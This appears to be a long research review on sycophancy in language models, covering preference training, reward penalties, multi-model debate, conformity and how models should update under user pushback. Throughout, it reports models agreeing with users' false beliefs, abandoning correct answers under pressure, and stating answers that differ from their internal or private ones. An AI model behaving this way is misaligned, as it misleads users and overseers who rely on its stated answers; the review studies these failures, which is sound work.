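Preference training can only amplify agreement that the model already produces. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is in place before preference training begins. They tested three openly documented models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training to see whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

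The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Across nine comparisons, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The larger increases came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. On the advice test, for example, that stage raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%.

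This is strong evidence against blaming preference training for most of the sycophancy in these three models. It is consistent with the mathematics, in which training can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on which answers the reward scores higher. But it doesn't show what happens with stronger optimisation or with ratings like those in the GPT-4o update. Some of the earlier sycophancy may also come indirectly from raters, because developers sometimes take example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does.

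### Changing the reward

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the 60% example, the penalty is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead and keeps the rate of agreement at the original 30% without lowering it. They prove that this penalty changes the ideal trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase, but they haven't tested it.

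A harder problem is identifying the false beliefs. If developers ask the same raters to do it, the raters will miss the misconceptions that most of them share. Penalizing all agreement avoids this step but could teach the model to contradict users who are right.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty of this kind. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. A language model then commented on 300 poems after being told that the user liked or disliked them. As the reward was used to select from more candidate comments, the selected comments depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised one. Judging a poem is largely a matter of taste, so the result doesn't show that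 the penalty would protect a correct factual answer. Papadatos and Freedman also left open how much the penalty would worsen the comments in other ways.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides the reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure, consistency, factual correctness and a penalty on agreement. The aim is for a model to ignore a user's claim to authority but still respond to evidence. The paper presents its results as a controlled case study on authority cues and doesn't claim to eliminate sycophancy in general.

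Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler change, adding a message in which the user asked for truthful answers before the reward model scored the conversation. Selecting answers by these scores produced less sycophancy than selecting by the original scores, but much more than selecting with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The sycophancy therefore came partly from the lack of such a request and partly from the reward model's inability to recognise truthful answers reliably.

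### Changing who or what gives the reward

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Suppose raters always prefer the answer that matches their own belief. If users who hold a misconception rate the answers to their own messages, they will all prefer the answer that agrees with them. If other people rate those answers and 20% of them share the misconception, the other 80% will prefer the correction, so training will favour it.

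The benefit disappears when the misconception is common. If 60% of the new raters also believe that switching doors makes no difference, 60% will still vote for the wrong answer. Nobody has directly tested the conjecture, but Sharma and colleagues found that even raters who hadn't written the messages sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood. Using separate raters should reduce the temptation to favour one's own view, but it won't help if they don't know the right answer either.

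Checkable rewards, such as marks against an answer key, avoid this problem, because an answer of 1/2 earns no points when the key gives 2/3, even if raters prefer it. But these rewards cover only questions with checkable answers, and a model may still flatter users on other questions. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a further stage of training on checkable rewards. During that stage, sycophancy rose slightly or moderately in five of six comparisons, and echoing users' opinions rose by almost 12 percentage points in one model. The stage wasn't designed to reduce sycophancy, so this shows only that rewarding checkable answers doesn't automatically reduce it.

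Developers can also write principles and have another model judge answers by them, in which case the wording matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of rules, and on an opposing set that played the value down.

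After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposing rules and 37.9% for neutral ones. The gap between the promoting and opposing rules had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to about 3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values because they were likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant principle can encourage sycophancy, but not how often it does. Even a good principle isn't enough if nobody checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

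Because much of the habit forms earlier, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing better training data from the start. For each of their models, the four datasets most strongly linked to an internal marker of sycophancy consisted of example answers rather than preference comparisons. They didn't retrain the models without those datasets, so nobody knows how much removing them would help.

### Why developers keep using ratings

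Ratings can make a model more truthful as well as more agreeable. InstructGPT did better than its predecessor on tests of truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model made a deliberately sycophantic model more truthful, although the reward model sometimes scored false answers above true ones. Removing ratings would give up these gains, along with information about clarity and tone that answer keys don't contain.

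The case for ratings is weakest where raters can't check the answer and are likely to share a misconception. Even if developers use ratings there only to judge clarity and check correctness separately, they have to give correctness enough weight that a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by being better liked.

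## What happens to a correct minority in debate between models

In a debate between models, unlike in preference training, a correct minority can explain its answer. Suppose two models say that the chance of winning the Monty Hall problem by switching is 1/2, while a third says 2/3 and lists every case. The third model would lose a vote two to one. In a debate, the other two could check its list and change their answers, but the third could also drop its correct answer after seeing theirs.

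### The original procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the procedure that most later studies build on. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to use them as additional information and update its answer, which can repeat for several rounds. The main experiments used two rounds and three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

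One of their examples is a problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all, while another reached 225 by guessing. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560, then accepted 595 a round later.

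On sums with six numbers, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of three copies 69%, and a debate 82%. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, but with only 100 problems, the difference between voting and debate could be luck. In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which a vote on the starting answers could not have produced.

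Du and colleagues also found the copies rather "agreeable", and suggested that preference training might be partly responsible. Prompts that encouraged copies to rely on their own solutions made debates longer and the final answers better. Most debates ended in agreement, but the copies sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

Copies of a model were hard to persuade about a fact when they had all given the same first answer, and easy to persuade when their first answers differed. A correct minority exists only when first answers differ, so it tends to arise on questions where the copies are easy to persuade. The minority could therefore win over the others or abandon its correct answer.

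### How much a vote already achieves

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether the benefit comes from the debate or just from having several answers. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions and compared a majority vote on the first answers with several forms of debate over two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Best form of debate |
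|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Debate was usually more accurate than a single copy of the model but less accurate than a vote, which took far less compute. There were exceptions, such as commonsense questions, where Qwen scored 86% after two rounds of debate and 83% with a vote. On arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found the largest gain from debate, Qwen scored 99% with a vote, 76% after two rounds in which every copy read all the others, and 67% after five.

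To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues represent each copy's belief as a set of counts. Suppose a copy has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. It gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round it reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If every copy started with the same counts, three of the five answers will be right on average, so the expected belief after the round is

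(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

which is where it started. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Individual debates still move the belief. If four of the five copies happen to answer correctly, it rises to 0.7, and if only one does, it falls to 0.4. Debate therefore strengthens whichever side happens to be larger, and over many questions the gains and losses cancel out.

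A majority vote of five independent copies that are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time. If the copies first debate for one round under the counting rule, the vote is right about 67% of the time, because they all shift their answers in the same direction.

The argument assumes that when a copy revises its beliefs, it adds one to the count for each answer it sees, whatever reasoning comes with it, so a complete list of cases has the same effect as a guess. The proof shows what would happen if models treated each other's answers purely as votes, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts. Qwen's results on arithmetic are harder to reconcile with the theory, since five rounds of debate left the group less accurate than a single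 copy (67% against 81%).

The researchers also changed the debate so that any copy that gave the right answer had to keep it. This raised accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds from 50% to 68%, and the average over all seven question sets reached 83%, well above a plain vote. Abandoning correct answers therefore lowers accuracy considerably, but this method of preventing it needs an answer key. The researchers tested two rules that don't. One made copies keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority, and the other made them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These rules raised the average after five rounds from about 71% to 75% or 76%, still slightly below a plain vote. Both protect correct majorities and would make it even harder for a correct minority to win.

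### Puzzles with one right answer

Debate should help most when models can check each other's arguments. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The models had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about one another. Each team, usually of three models, began with every model assigning all the roles independently. The models then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model decided whether to change its answer.

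| Characters in the puzzle | Team fully correct before debate | Team fully correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

The team's answer was decided by majority vote both before and after the debate, so voting can't explain these gains. Some of the improvement may come from the extra work rather than the other models' arguments, because the models first had to settle every role at once and then debated the roles one by one. GPT-5 also broke ties in the final vote, but that can't account for the whole gain because individual models improved too, from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles.

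Models that began a discussion in a correct majority were right at the end more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite switched in only 3.6% in one of its teams.

A correct model that is outnumbered two to one has to persuade only one of the others to reverse the vote, provided it keeps its own answer. As a rough illustration, if each opponent independently switches 30% of the time, at least one will switch in 51% of debates. If each switches 3.6% of the time, at least one will switch in 7%. The same correct argument can therefore be much more likely to reverse the vote against some opponents than against others.

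Models in the minority kept correct answers more often than they corrected mistaken ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards a model's own first answer. Such a bias leads models to keep some correct minority answers, but also mistaken ones.

Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they were more strongly associated with a good final result than any other change, especially on the larger puzzles. To see what made the difference, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Models that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while the rate for those that didn't was mostly below 55%. Some of this gap would be expected whatever the models were doing, because an argument for the right answer is more likely to be rated highly.

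### When to overturn a two-to-one vote

A system could also leave the debate as it is and change how it uses the final votes. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six public tests, first alone and then through two rounds of debate. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Siding with the minority on exactly those 175 questions would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

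The majority was still right much more often. He and his colleagues count it as right in the other 511 splits, almost three for every split in which the minority was right, though both sides may sometimes have been wrong on questions with several options. The minority's share of correct answers ranged from 14% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, to 47% on a set of commonsense questions, where the majority was only slightly more reliable than the lone dissenter.

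He and colleagues blame the defeat of correct minorities on errors that the models share. Models do share errors, but the 25.5% figure doesn't show it. When three equally accurate, independent judges split two to one on a yes-or-no question, two opposing votes cancel out, so the majority is only as reliable as a single judge. If each judge were right 74.5% of the time, the minority would be right in 25.5% of splits without any shared errors.

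Their program for rescuing correct minorities is a classifier that estimates, from a record of the debate, how likely the minority is to be right. It uses 22 features:

- Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout, how often it introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at the start.
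- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate without the answer key. It scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, for example, and counts the models that switched without giving a substantive reason.

The classifier adds up the results of many small decision trees learned from split debates with known answers. It overturns the vote only when its estimate exceeds a threshold. For each test, He and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain while preserving at least 95% of correct majority verdicts. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 for school mathematics to 0.94 for WinoGrande.

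| Method | Votes rightly overturned | Votes wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The classifier intervened in 48 cases and was right in 39 of them (81.2%). It left the other 136 correct minorities outvoted. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were right, perhaps because a debate about a calculation clearly shows who has found an error. Seven of its nine mistakes were on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

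GPT-4o did worse as a judge than no intervention. He et al. think it shared the debaters' blind spots. But even a judge with useful information can do harm, because the minority is usually wrong. The odds that it is right are 175/511, or about 0.34. GPT-4o sided with the minority in 40% of the splits where the minority was right and 18% of the others, so a GPT-4o verdict for the minority multiplied the odds by about 2.2, to 0.74. The minority was still more likely to be wrong than right. A verdict for the minority has to multiply the odds by more than 2.9 before following it does more good than harm. A classifier verdict for the minority multiplied them by about 12.7, because the classifier sided with the minority in only 1.8% of the splits where the minority was wrong.

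The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-4o, which had no threshold to make it more cautious. The classifier's results are also probably slightly inflated, because He and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same predictions they scored it on, and one of the six tests had only 33 splits. With a single threshold for all six tests, the best possible gain was 1.1 points. The classifier did not depend heavily on GPT-4o, since removing GPT-4o's eight features reduced the gain only from 1.7 points to 1.4.

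### Persuasion and going along

A model may join the majority because an argument convinced it, or it may just go along with the others. The transcript can look the same either way, but if the model would have agreed with anything the others said, its agreement adds no evidence that they are right.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside models for signs of the difference. Their experiment follows the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose volunteers often went along with a group of actors who all gave a plainly wrong answer. A model, working alone, first completes a statement that takes two steps of reasoning, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", it has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. If the model answers correctly, three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer,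 such as "Rome", and the model answers again.

Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens to test whether a model that switched still represented "Spain". The lens translates the activity in one layer of the network into the words it makes the model more likely to produce later. They measured how often the original country ranked in the top 100 of more than 128,000 vocabulary entries, then subtracted the figure for an unrelated country. A score of 0 means the original country appeared there no more often than the unrelated one, and the maximum score is 1. They also repeated the experiment with the model's own earlier answer hidden from it.

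| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Trace of original premise, visible | Trace of original premise, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The traces come only from models that gave in. (The capital is just an illustration, and three of the four models never gave in on capitals. They switched on other facts, such as the country in which someone was born.)

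Giving in may have been reasonable, even though the experimenters had arranged for the peers to be wrong. Three independent peers who are each as reliable as the model outvote it three to one, so without other evidence it should usually defer. The large effect of the conversation's layout is harder to defend. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could read its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. The question and the peers' answers were the same in both cases, so most of its apparent steadfastness came from seeing that answer.

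The trace shows that the model represented a premise of its original answer while stating a different answer, but Ni and Zou caution that the trace is not a belief. The model may have worked out "Spain" again because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and the results with the earlier answer hidden suggest that it can. A missing trace also doesn't show that a model has changed its mind. In a control test, a coordinator told models which answer to state regardless of what they believed, and the trace almost vanished in three of the four models. Models that gave in also represented the premise behind the peers' answer, so a trace of the original premise doesn't mean that the model represented only that premise.

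There is some evidence that the retained premise can still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it in the two Qwen models, the models returned to their original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% when an unrelated premise was strengthened. The intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

These traces have not so far helped groups reach better answers. In free debates between three copies of a model, Ni and Zou took each copy's vote to be the answer its internal activity favoured. In the first round, these votes were no more accurate than the answers the copies stated, for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated answers were right 76% of the time and the internal votes 71%.

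### When a correct minority can grow

A simpler way to look for unspoken disagreement is to ask the models privately. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, compared what models stated in a discussion with what they answered when queried separately and promised that nobody would see the reply. A model withholds dissent when it states the majority's answer in the discussion but gives a different one in private. Mansuri and colleagues claim only that the two answers differ, not that the private one is what the model believes.

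They work out how much withholding a correct minority can survive. Imagine a large group in which almost every model is wrong, and follow one that is right. Each model reads the statements of at least three others, so the correct model faces a wrong majority. Four probabilities determine what happens next:

- c is the probability that a model facing an opposed majority withholds its own answer and states the majority's.
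- a is the probability that a model that withholds then adopts the majority's answer in private too.
- s is the probability that a model that states its own answer reconsiders it when all the others disagree. If only some of them disagree, the probability is smaller in proportion.
- r is the probability that a model that reconsiders ends up with the right answer.

If the correct model withholds its answer, it still has the right answer in private with probability 1 − a, and it influences nobody. If it speaks, it reconsiders and loses the right answer with probability s(1 − r), but others can read its statement. If each model reads q others, the correct model has q readers on average. Its statement is 1/q of what each of them reads, so each reconsiders with probability s/q and, if it does, ends up right with probability r. The expected number of converts is therefore q × (s/q) × r = sr.

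Ignoring a delay of one round that doesn't affect the threshold, each correct model is replaced on average by

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − s(1 − r) + sr)

correct models. Writing g for s(2r − 1), the net rate of correction, this simplifies to

1 − ca + (1 − c)g

The correct minority grows if the result is above 1, which requires (1 − c)g to be greater than ca. In other words, the gain from speaking must exceed the loss from withholding and then adopting the majority's answer. Solving for c gives the threshold:

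c < g / (g + a)

Suppose s = 1 and r = 0.8, so that g = 0.6, and let a = 0.5. The threshold withholding rate is then 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If models withhold 40% of the time, the number of correct models is multiplied by 1.16 in the next round. If they withhold 70% of the time, the number is multiplied by 0.83, and the minority dies out as the rounds continue.

Withholding does no lasting damage by itself, because models that privately keep the right answer can still state it later. The threshold is therefore 1 when a is 0. If models that reconsider are no more likely to end up right than wrong, g is zero or negative and the minority can't grow even if every model speaks freely. Choi and colleagues' counting rule resembles the case where g and c are both 0. The formula then gives exactly 1, and the minority neither grows nor shrinks on average. So their disagreement with researchers who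 find that debate helps is largely about whether models recognise a correct answer when they read one.

The threshold applies to a minority that starts very small. When withholding is above the threshold, the right answer can still prevail if enough models start with that answer.

### Tests of the threshold

Mansuri and colleagues tested the prediction with nine models on an artificial hiring problem. Five copies of a model form a panel that has to choose the candidate with more positive findings. They all read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most panellists also have private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, which leaves the weaker one ahead by four to three. A few have notes that put the stronger candidate ahead. If the panel pooled all its findings, the stronger candidate would always win.

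An initial vote therefore goes to the weaker candidate unless enough panellists have the better notes, even though each has counted correctly. In each of three rounds, each panellist states a recommendation and may reveal one private note. The gain from discussion is the accuracy of the panel's final vote minus the accuracy of its initial vote.

Withholding was most common when the instructions valued team cohesion and least common when they asked for honest dissent. As the theory predicts, discussion helped a panel less the further its withholding rate was above its own threshold. The same pattern appeared in two of three other problem sets. It was unclear in the third, whose questions require several documents. There, reconsidering did more harm than good and the estimated threshold was zero.

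Other effects of the instructions could explain part of this, so Mansuri and colleagues also fixed the withholding rate directly in four models. Forcing models always to withhold nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them never to withhold increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already agreed.

Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often, but their rates of withholding were still above their thresholds under all the instructions. They were also more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, which lowers the threshold. When the researchers turned reasoning off (or down, for one model), withholding didn't change consistently, but the models privately adopted the majority's answer less often, net correction rose, and discussion helped more. Reasoning models also tended to reveal the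 notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini more often revealed enough notes to settle the question, and it gained more from discussion despite being a weaker model.

This doesn't mean that reasoning makes a model worse at recognising a good argument. The panellists could only name a candidate and reveal a note, so none of them could present anything like a full list of the Monty Hall cases. The theory also predicted fewer recoveries from a wrong start than the panels made. Those recoveries happened when panellists revealed hidden notes, and the formula accounts only for stated answers, not for evidence.

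### Changes of answer that are not conformity

A model that drops its answer during a debate might have dropped it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering with no information about the others, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

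When copies reconsidered alone, with no information about the others, they changed 37% of their answers. When they saw the others' answers, they changed 47%, and more than half of these changes were by copies that had also changed when they reconsidered alone. Counting every change in a debate as conformity would therefore greatly overstate how much the copies conformed.

Hao and colleagues use the term only for a copy that kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29%. The copy corrected a mistake in 349 of these cases, gave up a right answer in 295, and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 316.

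The copies had some ability to recognise the right answer, though not much. The nearly equal numbers of corrections and new errors understate this ability, because about half of the copies that were wrong, and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, had no correct answer among the others to adopt. Hao and colleagues compared cases in which a correct answer was available, adjusting for how many other copies supported a copy's original answer. Copies adopted a correct answer 33% of the time and a wrong one 24% of the time.

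Numbers had a much larger effect. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of four peers gave the correct answer:

| Correct peers out of four | GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer facing three wrong ones made only a small difference. The effect was much larger when the correct answer had as much support as the alternative.

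Arguments can also mislead. On questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, it adopted one peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no explanation, 78% when the peer added general remarks that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead, with rates of 20%, 12% and 37% respectively. A minority with a sound argument would presumably do better with models that respond to the content of an explanation than with models that are swayed merely because one is given.

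Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the copies' first answers. This rose to 77.35% after the copies read each other's reasoning, and to the same figure when each copy reconsidered alone, which used far less computation. Reading the others' reasoning made the majority right on 107 questions that it got wrong after reconsidering alone, and wrong on another 107 that it had got right. This was one round of discussion between copies of a single model, so a longer debate between different models might do better.

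One possible remedy is to tell models to stand firm, which Hao and colleagues tried. They predicted which copies were most likely to adopt another's answer and told the top fifth to think independently. These copies made fewer harmful changes (by 1.4 percentage points) but also fewer helpful ones (by 2.1 points), and their accuracy didn't detectably change. When the researchers used the answer key to select only copies that had started out right, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy among those most at risk by 14.6 points. Without the key, they couldn't tell from the prediction which copies were right.

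*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead controls which of the other models' answers each model reads. After every round, it measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are, and a separate program uses the result to choose which answers to show each model. The program learns from a reward for correct final answers, so, like the classifier in Minority Sentinel, it needs questions with known answers.

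## Telling steadfastness from stubbornness

When Hao and colleagues told copies of GPT-4o to think independently, the copies made fewer harmful changes to their answers but also fewer helpful ones. A steadfast model and a stubborn one may keep the same answer against the same objection, but the stubborn one keeps it even though the objection gave it enough reason to change.

Warranted updating means changing an answer as far as the new evidence supports, judged by what the model could have known at the time. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this standard by arguing that a model doesn't know the right answer when it has to decide.

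Checking whether the model ended up right doesn't show whether it had good reason to change its answer. Suppose a model gives the right dose of a medicine, a doctor pastes in a page from the hospital's drug guide with a lower figure, and the model changes its answer. If the page has a misprint, the model ends up wrong, but it was reasonable to trust the guide. Another model drops a wrong dose just because the user typed "Are you sure?" and happens to land on the right one, but it might have dropped a right answer just as easily.

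Over many cases, a model that updates as far as the evidence supports should be right more often than one that always gives way or one that never does. Researchers can therefore use answer keys to compare models if they know what evidence each message contained.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and users object to 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An objection is four times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it divides the odds that the answer is right by four, from 19:1 to 4.75:1. The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 95% to about 83%.

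Out of 1,000 answers, users would object to 95 of the 950 right ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. A model that kept its answer every time would be wrong after 20 of the 115 objections. If it had no other evidence, none of those 20 mistakes would show that it was stubborn.

The same objection should overturn a less certain answer. If the model's credence is 75%, the objection lowers its odds from 3 to 0.75 and its credence to 43%. It should then switch its answer to a yes-or-no question, and at least recheck its answer if there are more than two options. Silence is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Users accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without comment, so silence raises a credence of 95% to about 97%.

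If a second user independently objects, the credence falls from 83% to 54%, and a third independent objection lowers it to 23%. But if one user objects three times, the second and third objections add very little evidence, because someone who has objected once will probably repeat the objection whether or not they are right.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports how often real users pushed back when an assistant disagreed with them. They did so 23.8% of the time when an AI judge considered the assistant's position incorrect, and 19.3% of the time when the judge considered it correct. At those rates, an objection would lower an assistant's confidence in its position from 95% only to 94%. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of 150 cases, the rates were 27% and 14%, which would lower it to 91%. Mistakes by the judges would tend to hide a difference between the two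 rates, so real objections may be somewhat stronger evidence than this. Still, people have a motive to object when an assistant contradicts them, whether or not it is correct.

A language model playing the user pushed back 48.8% of the time when the assistant's position was judged incorrect and 21.1% when it was judged correct. Tests with simulated users may therefore make objections look more informative than they are.

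### Pushback as a reason to check again

In many experiments an objection contains no evidence, because the researchers challenge every answer, right or wrong. Such an objection may still help if it makes the model check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested this by telling four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer to a multiple-choice question.

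The result depended on how much the models could write before answering again. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it gives up, the change in accuracy is

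(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge therefore helps when the model's accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold was about 76% and its accuracy was 66%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose. On a set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B had an accuracy of 76.6%, above its threshold of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell by about a point after the challenge, although the drop could be chance.

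*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a much worse result for two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Under pushback, they gave up 42% to 43% of their right answers and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would raise their accuracy only if it started below about 24%. These models were smaller than Lee's, and the questions and styles of pushback also differed, so reply length may not explain the contrast.

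A model that rechecks its answer and finds a mistake has a good reason to change it. The reason is the mistake rather than the user's doubt, so a model that finds nothing wrong and changes its answer anyway does so without that reason.

### Training a model not to give way

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small models gave up right answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones after reading evidence. The questions covered common misconceptions, little-known facts, claims to verify, and mathematics. The evidence was a reference note supporting the right answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's own opinion.

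| Model | Gave up right answers under pressure | Corrected wrong answers after a neutral note | Corrected wrong answers after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The same note influenced the models less when it came from the user. To apply "pressure", the user both expressed doubt and suggested a particular wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated these two parts and found that, for short factual answers, the suggested answer has nearly all the effect. The first column may therefore show how readily models adopt a suggestion rather than how they respond to disapproval.

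Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of responses in which the better one kept a right answer under pressure. On the claims to verify, this lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave up right answers by 32.9 percentage points. But its rate of justified corrections also fell, by 53.7 points with the neutral notes and 48.9 points with the user's notes.

The training examples showed only cases in which the model should keep its answer, so Llama may simply have learned to keep answers. Results from training that also included cases in which it should change its answer support this explanation. With both kinds of example, Llama gave up right answers 26.4 points less often on the same task and made justified corrections slightly more often.

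Training a model only to resist pressure doesn't always make it less willing to accept justified corrections. On questions about little-known facts, this training reduced Llama 3.1's yielding to pressure by 41.9 points and increased its justified corrections by about 10 points. But training on examples of both behaviours failed to improve both in seven of the 16 pairings of model and question set. Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, became more likely to give way on all four question sets after training meant to make it firmer.

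Ma and colleagues also looked for the neurons in each network that mattered most for the two behaviours. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for one behaviour were also in the top 50 for the other. This overlap may help explain the trade-off. But because they compared each kind of follow-up message with no message at all, some of the shared neurons may just help the model read any follow-up message.

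The test of justified corrections also has a gap, because every note supported the right answer. A model that always followed whatever was labelled as a reference note would have got a perfect score.

### Following users and following reliable sources

Preference training can reward agreement with the user, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that approval-seeking explains only part of sycophancy. They gave four leading models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and varied the source to which they attributed the sentence. The models followed an expert or a textbook far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the professor's.

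The models followed the user's mistaken belief about as often when they expected only a private grader to see the answer as when they expected the user to see it. This suggests that they treated the user's belief as evidence and gave it too much weight, rather than simply saying what the user wanted to hear.

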